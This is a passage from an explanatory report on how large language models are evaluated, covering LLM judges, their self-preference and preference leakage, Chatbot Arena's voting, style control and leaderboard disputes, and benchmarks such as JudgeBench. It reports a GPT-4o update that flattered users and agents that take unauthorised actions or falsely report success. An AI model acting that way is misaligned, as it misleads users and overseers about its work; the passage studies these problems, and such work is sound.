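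Han and Kim tested this with their three low-cost judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They used the 23 pairs of models in which voters had a statistically significant favourite. A judge reached a conclusion on a pair if the win rate from its verdicts was significantly different from 50%, and two judges confirmed each other if they reached the same conclusion.

| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion, out of 23 | Conclusions that matched voters |
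|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of single judges' conclusions matched the voters', compared with 90% of those confirmed by a second judge. This supported the researchers' hypothesis, but the whole gain came from Luna, whose conclusions were right only half the time. Adding a second judge removed most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 of the 23 comparisons without an answer. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't improve accuracy because both were wrong about the same pair.

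An evaluator without human votes cannot tell which situation applies. Comparing against a second judge is a reasonable way to detect a problem, since frequent disagreement means at least one judge is unsuitable. Agreement between the judges is much weaker evidence that their conclusion is right.

Han and Kim originally planned to include a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing some of the results. They disclose this and say the reason was practical. The change still matters because the result depends heavily on one bad judge, and a different fourth low-cost judge could have made confirmation look more or less useful.

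### Panels of judges

A panel takes a majority vote among several judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. The panels in the July audit were right less often than such calculations predicted.

On the Arena data, Flash-Lite alone also matched voters better than the majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges, which had a lower kappa (0.267) and a lower tau (0.778). In the test with 23 pairs, the panel reached 21 conclusions, 20 of which matched the voters'.

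A panel still gives some protection against choosing a poor judge. Its ranking of the models was closer to the voters' ranking than those of Opus, Sonnet or Luna, and someone choosing a judge blindly could easily have picked one of those three. But comparing judges with a small set of human votes would be a better way to choose. Flash-Lite matched voters on about 70% of decisive pairs and Luna on about 54%, so a hundred votes would nearly always show which of them to use. Telling Flash-Lite from Haiku would take thousands of votes, but picking the wrong one would hardly matter.

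### Why checks of consistency can mislead

Evaluators also check judges without human votes, for example by swapping the order of the answers or looking for cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that such checks can make a capable judge look bad, because most of the inconsistency comes from pairs of nearly equal answers.

Their argument starts from the difference between two items' Bradley–Terry strengths, Δ. The logarithms of the probabilities of the two possible results differ by exactly that amount:

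log P(stronger wins) − log P(weaker wins) = Δ

If the stronger item in a pair should win 52% of the time, Δ is 0.08, and the two verdicts are almost equally likely. If it should win 95% of the time, Δ is 2.94. A wrong verdict on the second pair is therefore about 37 times as strong a sign of a faulty judge as one on the first, but plain agreement and order-swap tests count both mistakes equally.

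Brocai and Becker simulated judges that each agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges that made more of their mistakes on lopsided pairs, and fewer on close ones, produced much worse rankings.

The researchers then had six small models compare texts that people had already rated: 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B on the reading passages, where it kept the same verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, and on 9% of the closest quarter of pairs. Yet its ranking of the passages had a correlation of 0.676 with the teachers' ranking, slightly below the 0.691 of GPT-5.4 nano, which kept its verdict 78% of the time.

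Across the six models and two sets of texts, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the most unequal quarter of pairs, 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter, and 0.56 with consistency over all pairs. The 0.56 correlation is not statistically significant with 12 data points.

Contradictions among three texts, such as cycles, predicted ranking accuracy about as well as overall consistency did. Their correlation with ranking accuracy was −0.61, which is also not statistically significant. Strict cycles almost never occurred. Most contradictions involved ties, where the judge could not separate A from B or B from C but preferred A to C. That is sensible if the two small differences add up to one large enough to notice.

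The Arena study offers some support from a more relevant setting. Opus was the most consistent of Han and Kim's judges. It gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 89.4% of comparisons, compared with 83.0% for Haiku, but Haiku's ranking was closer to the voters'.

But the argument works best when errors are random and quality varies widely. If a judge decides every close pair in favour of the longer answer, its errors will add up in the win rate of a model that always writes longer answers. Developers comparing two versions of a model may have few pairs that aren't close. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and as leaderboards compare models of nearly equal strength, as the top of Arena's leaderboard already does. Their advice to report consistency separately for close and lopsided pairs is still sound, although it requires an independent way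 to tell which pairs are close.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All the checks described so far treat the human verdict as correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens when several verdicts are defensible. In the coffee example, an annotator may see that each answer suits a different reader. If the form allows only one choice, the annotator has to pick one, and nobody reading the record can tell that the other verdict would also have been acceptable.

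Guerdan and colleagues separate three reasons why people's ratings of an item differ. Raters may interpret the task differently, they may make mistakes, or they may consider several options reasonable and break the tie in different ways. In their notation, the observed choices are

O = F × E × θ

where θ describes which sets of options raters would accept after careful thought, E adds their mistakes, and F describes how they choose when the form allows only one option. Very different values of θ can produce the same O. If 80% of raters choose answer A, perhaps 80% of them think only A is acceptable, or perhaps all of them would accept either and 80% have a habit of choosing the longer one.

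This can make the usual check select the wrong judge. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs have a clearly better answer. In the other 60, either answer is acceptable, and people tend to choose the longer one. Judge X also chooses the longer answer in those 60 pairs but gets 10 of the 40 clear ones wrong. Judge Y gets all 40 clear ones right and picks at random in the other 60.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
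| Matches on the 40 clear pairs | 30 | 40 |
| Matches on the 60 open pairs | 60 | about 30 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | about 70% |
| Unacceptable verdicts | 10 | 0 |

An evaluator who looks only at agreement will choose X, although Y never gives a verdict that people would reject.

The researchers tested for this problem using five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for multiple reasonable ratings. The size of the effect may differ when judges compare two answers instead of rating toxicity, but the formula applies to any form that offers a win, a tie and a loss.

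Their remedy is to let people mark every option they consider reasonable, at least for the sample used to check the judge. A simpler version adds an option such as "maybe" with a clear instruction to use it whenever more than one rating is defensible. An ordinary tie option is not a full substitute, because annotators also use it when everyone would agree that two answers are equally good.

However, some evaluators want the forced choice. If customers must pick one product and most will choose the longer answer when in doubt, judge X predicts their choices better.

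### Measuring self-preference

A judge that favours its own answers makes a one-sided error that can reverse a result. The simplest measure of self-preference compares the scores a model gives itself with those it gives others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that this measure mixes bias with quality, since a strong model may give itself high marks because its answers are good. They separate the two by using gold judgments as a stand-in for each answer's true quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use expert human ratings for the same purpose and still find that some judges favour their own answers and those of related models.

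Even with a trustworthy standard, a judge can appear biased just by being bad at judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as how often a judge chooses its own answer minus how often its answer is really better. This equals

bias = (share of its answers that are worse × chance of choosing them) − (share that are better × chance of rejecting them)

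Suppose a weak model gives the better answer in 30 of 100 comparisons and, when it judges those comparisons itself, makes random errors 20% of the time. It will wrongly choose 14 of its 70 worse answers and wrongly reject 6 of its 30 better ones, so it will choose its own answer 38 times instead of 30. The 8-point difference looks like self-preference but comes entirely from random errors.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a comparison group. They took the questions on which a judge had given the worse answer and measured how likely it was to vote for that answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the opponent's, and had the judge vote again. The question is just as hard the second time, but neither answer is the judge's own. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

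They applied this to 37,448 pairs, reproducing the methods of four earlier studies. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the earlier methods had measured. The table gives some individual results.

| Judge | Task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers |
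|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (open requests) | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | AlpacaEval | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH-500 | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

By the old measure, GPT-4 looked more biased on news summaries than Gemma did on open requests. With the comparison group included, Gemma showed a large preference for its own answers, and GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own poor summaries than other models' poor summaries.

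The average of 89.6% makes the problem look smaller than it is for some judges, because models with negative results, like GPT-4, offset those with a real preference. A 23-point preference is large enough to change the outcome of most comparisons. Larger models still tended to show more self-preference after the correction, and having judges reason step by step first did not reliably reduce it.

The comparison group also has weaknesses. For open-ended tasks, other language models judged which answer was worse. One bad answer can be worse than another, although Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only answers with the same mistake or from models of similar ability. If a judge also favours related models and some of the replacement answers came from them, the method would miss part of the bias. Most of the judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

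Han and Kim compared newer judges with human voters. They measured how much more often each judge favoured a company's models than voters did, then compared the result for the judge's own company with the results for the others. Flash-Lite favoured Google's models by an extra 19 percentage points, Opus favoured Anthropic's by 17 and Sonnet by 13. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth.

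Haiku went the other way, with a score of 14 points against Anthropic's models. Luna had no clear preference for OpenAI's models but favoured Anthropic's by 25 points more than voters did. Choosing a judge from a company with no model in the contest therefore removes an obvious conflict of interest but doesn't make the judge neutral. These differences don't prove bias, because voters may have underrated the models the judges favoured.

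### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on its answers. Developers often train a smaller model, the student, to imitate example answers written by a strong model. If the strong model later judges the student against its rivals, it may reward it because the student's answers sound familiar. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found this bias across several models and benchmarks. The paper considers three cases: the judge and the model that wrote the training examples are the same, one derives from the other, or both belong to the same family.

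Li et al. describe this as harder to detect than other known biases. The student has its own name and may come from a different company, so a rule against models judging their own answers would not exclude the judge. An evaluator would need to know where the student's training data came from, and developers don't always publish that.

As with self-preference, a high win rate does not prove leakage, because good training examples can make the student better. A fair test would check whether only the related judge puts the student ahead when people and unrelated judges compare the same answers.

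The effect may also depend on the task. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared how judges trained to have different characters scored short stories. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family.

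## Observation of public voting at Arena

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now the largest preference evaluation. Visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). They write their own requests and get no definition of "better", so researchers can observe which answers they choose but have to work out the reasons afterwards.

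### How the site collects and counts votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the founding paper. The founders asked visitors to compare answers because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one scoring rubric. Visitors can continue the conversation before voting, and they can declare a tie or press "both are bad" instead of choosing a winner. The site filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker. In the data up to January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English.

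The site chooses which two models to show. The founding paper's rule favours pairs where one more vote would reduce uncertainty most:

chance of showing a pair ∝ σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

Here σ is the spread of the votes on that pair and n is the number of votes so far. A pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to appear as a pair with 1,000 votes and the same spread. In a simulation, estimating win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this rule, compared with 6,800 with random pairing. Estimating the overall scores took only about 5% fewer votes. To stop frequently shown pairs from dominating, Arena gives each of their votes less weight when it fits the Bradley–Terry model.

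A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Several models can therefore share first place.

The ranking also depends on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues sorted the requests into 600 topics, none larger than about 1% of the total. They then had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. If more programmers had visited the site, GPT-4's lead would have been larger.

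### Crowd votes against expert votes

To check the quality of the votes, the founders selected 160 comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged these comparisons again without knowing the models' names, checking facts with a search engine and taking three to five minutes on each.

| Agreement between | GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo |
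|---|---|---|
| Visitors and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

But GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents that high agreement was easy to reach. In the two matchups, visitors preferred it 81% and 76% of the time, and the experts preferred it 83% to 89% of the time. Leaving ties aside, a visitor and an expert who chose it that often without reading the answers would agree on 67% to 75% of comparisons. Visitors picked the right winner in both matchups, but by a smaller majority than the experts, as random mistakes would produce. The check doesn't show whether visitors can tell apart two models of nearly equal strength.

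The founders acknowledged other limits. They expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, whose requests may differ from those of people using AI at work, and they noted that the votes measured helpfulness rather than safety.

### The case for a live test

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, which a model may have seen in training. In its leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, defends its method by saying that real people supply a constant stream of new requests. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told Mexico Business News, in *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* (2026), that to measure AI's usefulness "we need to put it in the hands of real users".

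This is an advantage over MT-Bench, whose questions anyone can download, but the requests are less fresh than the argument implies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 requests that Arena had sent to models made by Cohere, where several of the researchers work. About a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena reduces the problem by removing the most heavily repeated requests from its data.

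New requests also don't prevent a developer from learning what voters like. A developer who knows that voters prefer long answers with lists can apply this to a question nobody has asked before.

### Subtracting the effect of style

In August 2024, visitors ranked the small model GPT-4o mini level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was better. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, suspected length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which works like the length correction for AlpacaEval but covers four features:

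log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The s terms are the models' Bradley–Terry strengths. The z terms are differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight given to one of these differences. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' combined total and then rescales it. A gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) is therefore large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but negligible between answers of 500 and 520.

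The formula can separate strength from style because a model's answers vary in length. If a model does better when its answer is the longer one, the formula attributes the difference to length. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by strength, s, alone.

Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists had 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56% of the time. The correction changed some ranks a lot.

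| Model | All requests, before | All requests, after | Hard requests, before | Hard requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Style control, like the AlpacaEval correction, can wrongly attribute the effect of one feature to another that tends to occur with it. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be longer and part of the effect of length was attributed to lists. The effect of content can be attributed to length in the same way. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS planned randomised trials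 to separate the effects of length and content.

The formula also corrects only for the features included in it. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone after noticing that newer models sounded more expressive. A confident wrong answer of normal length and plain layout would still keep its advantage.

Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. In 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through the conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each of these biases.

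### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Arena's visitors had voted on a different version, which beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena called the tested version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and said it would rank the released version and tighten its rules.

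Surge AI's critique of the leaderboard includes an answer from the customised Maverick model. Asked what time it was, the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but did not answer the question.

If Arena had required the tested model to match the released one, readers would have seen a score for the released model. Meta could still have released the customised version, and its ranking would then have been a fair record of visitors' preferences. The episode is therefore evidence that a developer can raise its score by training for votes, but it doesn't show how much worse the customised model was at anything else.

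### Approval without a leaderboard

OpenAI had a similar problem that month with its own users' ratings. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update because the model had become too agreeable. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulsive decisions.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited the model's agreeableness. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Its release checks included no specific test for excessive agreement.

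Sharma and colleagues found that agreeing with the user changes an answer's chance of winning by only a few percentage points. Training can turn such a small preference into a large change in behaviour, because it rewards the same tendency in many conversations. People who try a new version briefly may also enjoy the flattery before they see any harm from it. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

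### Private tests and lucky scores

Singh and colleagues published their study of Arena in the same month. They combined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions under code names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. They found no such versions from academic laboratories. They identified the makers partly from the models' descriptions of themselves, so individual attributions may be wrong.

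A company could publish only its best version's score. This raises its expected score even if all the versions are identical, since some will score higher by chance. With 3,000 votes per version, each score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so a company testing 27 identical versions would gain roughly 13 points by luck.

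Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these numbers depend on how different the researchers assumed the versions were. It estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in.

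The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, to the real site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that published only the higher score would still have ranked four places higher than with the lower one. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point gap is slightly more than the roughly 34 points that chance could easily produce.

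New votes remove luck but not real differences in how much voters like each version. If the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, picking the best raises the score by about 40 points, and nearly all of that gain will remain after later votes. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is true if the version visitors like most is also the most useful. But if it is only better at pleasing them, as the customised Maverick seems to have been, private testing helps companies find the most pleasing version instead.

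In its first public reply, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it did not address companies' incentive to submit dozens of versions without disclosing the unreleased ones.

### Unequal access to data

Each comparison also gives developers a real request to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

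LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the site, and it understood the study to have claimed only 8.8%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The 8.8% covers only models with fully open-source licences, and adding open-weight models brings the study's total to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies submit more models because they make more.

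To measure how useful the data is, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. An LLM judge then compared their answers with Llama 3.1 8B's on 500 hard requests from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena's hard requests | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
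| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. LMArena points out that no human voted in this experiment, so it can't show how far a model would rise on the leaderboard. MMLU is also a poor check on whether the gains carry over, because a model can write much better answers for people everywhere without learning new facts. Free-form requests from another source would have been a better test.

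Retiring old models causes another problem. The study found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. The share of visitors' requests in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian keeps a score from the period when few people wrote in Russian. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through also changed the order of the others. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that the error can happen but doesn't measure its size on the real leaderboard.

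Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating after one of their own models received few votes. LMArena responds that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, including models that interpret images, and that this was more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI.

### What Arena changed

LMArena revised its policy in May 2025. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be labeled provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. The site also began to list the models it retires and promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard. In September it extended the label to every model that had first appeared under a code name.

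Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gives the rules as of 30 April 2026, addresses the Maverick problem by requiring a company that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one. Arena also promises less data than it did in the 2025 rules, now committing only to share portions of it from time to time.

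Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of versions that a company withdraws, and to allow perhaps three private versions at a time. These two changes would have done the most to limit private selection, but Arena adopted neither. Companies may still test as many private versions as Arena has room for, and only they see the results. People can also vote dishonestly to help or harm a model, so Arena limits votes per internet address, screens for bots and discards votes with statistically abnormal patterns.

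### The argument that the votes are worthless

Surge AI argues that Arena's unpaid visitors skim two answers for a couple of seconds, do not check facts and pick whichever looks more impressive, and that nobody removes voters who repeatedly reward invented facts. In its view, no statistical correction can make up for this lack of care. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

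The cake pan is a clear mistake, and the founders' own experts also found that visitors miss factual errors. The 52% is much harder to interpret because Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. It also gives no measurements to support the claim about two seconds. If the votes were representative and all had a clear winner, 52% would mean that visitors choose no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the founders' check, in which visitors favoured the stronger model about four times in five.

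Surge AI also has a commercial interest. The research firm Sacra notes in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* that public benchmarks help Surge AI sell data and evaluation products, so the company gains if developers lose confidence in free public votes. Readers can still check Surge AI's examples one by one.

### Revenue from the companies it ranks

Arena also has a commercial interest. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other businesses a service called AI Evaluations, which analyses in detail how models perform with Arena's visitors. Annualised revenue had passed $100 million by June 2026. Constantin reports that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million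 Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round.

Some of Arena's customers are laboratories whose models it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* describes this as a danger to public trust, since the business depends on people believing that nobody can buy a place on the leaderboard. This argument is about incentives and isn't evidence that payments have changed any scores. The unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues described predates the paid service.

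Even a small favour could matter because the top scores are so close. For a model facing opponents of equal strength, the 95% margin of error is roughly 680/√n points, where n is the number of votes it has received. That is about 21 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and about 7 points after 10,000. In Moondra and colleagues' figures for May 2026, neighbouring models in the top 50 were about one point apart on average. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 460,000 votes for each model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites another 2026 study in which removing a handful of votes could change which model came first.

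### Voters who become harder to please

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tested whether visitors' standards change over time. They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In their simple account of a vote, a visitor presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below a personal threshold. If visitors press that button more often while the models stay the same, either their thresholds have risen, they have become better at finding faults, or the requests or the site have changed.

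The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. Across the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new visitors with higher standards can't explain all of the increase. The researchers found the same trend on easy requests and in each of the seven most common languages. But their data had only labels from an LLM and no text, so they may have missed some ways in which requests became harder.

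The comparisons were much steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. This supports the founders' decision to ask for comparisons instead of scores, but it also means a leaderboard cannot show whether people are satisfied. An average model from August 2024 would have scored 78% against one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

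### Measures other than votes

Votes work less well for judging agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as building a program. A visitor who sees the finished program may not know that the agent deleted a file along the way. In June 2026 Arena opened Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens during real sessions. The signals Arena lists include whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again.

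Such signals need precise definitions, and Arena has already had to revise some of its own. Its steerability score, for example, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. Suppose one agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 18 of them when told, while another makes two mistakes and fixes one. The first would have scored 90% and the second 50%, although the second agent's user had far less to correct. Since September 2026 the score has counted every turn that Arena can judge, so getting things right the first time raises a model's score. In October Arena made a similar change to its score for running commands, which had given no credit to models that never failed. It also began using an LLM judge to decide what counts as a failure.

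Arena announced the October funding together with an Alignment Index, which tracks three kinds of misconduct in agents' sessions: taking actions the user did not authorise, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely reporting that a task is complete. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Voters could easily reward an agent that falsely reports success, because a user who believes the report has no reason to mark the agent down.

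## Checks against known answers, expert work and results

To measure how often users approve of an agent that has falsely reported success, researchers need tasks where they can establish the truth without relying on votes, such as questions with an answer key or programs with a set of tests. They can then check whether judges prefer the correct answers.

### Pairs in which one answer is right

Several of the trials described earlier tested LLM judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the request and the other does not. Zeng, Yu and colleagues presented it in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). Experts agreed on 94% of the pairs, so few of the judges' wrong verdicts can be explained by differences in taste.

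For the largest group of deceptive pairs, the researchers looked up a second request that was similar to the original but needed a different answer. A weak model answered the original request, and a stronger writer answered the similar one. This is like choosing between a plain pancake recipe and a beautifully written waffle recipe when someone asked for pancakes. The researchers then collected eight verdicts on each deceptive pair from judges based on ChatGPT, dropped the pairs these judges mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand. This filter helps explain why ChatGPT scored below chance on the remaining pairs.

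GPT-4 picked the right answer in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the deceptive ones. Adding a few rules to the prompt, including one to prioritize whether an answer faithfully carries out the request, raised its accuracy on deceptive pairs to 80.8%. It reached 82.8% when it also wrote its own criteria and answer before judging.

A careful reader can see whether an answer follows instructions, but may have to redo a calculation to find a mistake in it. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones on difficult questions. GPT-4o answered each question several times. When it was right on some attempts and wrong on others, the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, a judge gets little help from differences in style. The 350 pairs cover university-level exam questions, logic puzzles,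 mathematics competitions and programming contests. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
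| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reason at length before they answer, which helps them most as judges when they can work out the correct answer themselves. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its accuracy from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning pairs, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge pairs, probably because thinking longer doesn't supply a missing fact. These scores date from early 2025. Newer models solve such problems more reliably and should judge them better too.

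Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, but 50% is a high estimate of chance under their scoring rule. A judge that guesses independently each time will pick the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time. If GPT-4o always judged some pairs correctly and guessed this way on the rest, a score of 56.6% would mean it always judged 42% of all pairs correctly.

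The rule also favours reward models, which score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change their result. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% as a prompted judge, and a reward model built on it scored 62.3%. Part of that difference may come from the scoring rule.

### Judging a question without knowing the answer

Tan and colleagues also had some of the models answer the questions themselves. Overall, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each about as good at answering as at judging (54.6% and 56.6% for GPT-4o, 64.6% and 64.3% for Claude). But in mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75.0% of pairs correctly and solved 58.9% of the problems. In coding, it solved 73.8% of the problems and judged 59.5% of pairs correctly, while Claude solved 88.1% and judged 64.3% correctly.

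Some of the advantage in mathematics may be luck, since a judge has only two answers to choose from. The coding results are therefore more striking, although they come from only 42 pairs. A judge that only reads a program has to work out what it would do with every possible input. Running the program on a set of tests is better when evaluators can do it.

Models are especially bad at recognising their own mistakes. Claude's accuracy was 64.3% on pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, but 44.8% on a second set of pairs that Claude had written itself. Self-preference can't explain the drop, because both answers in each of those pairs were Claude's. The second set was only slightly harder for GPT-4o, which scored 53.9% on it.

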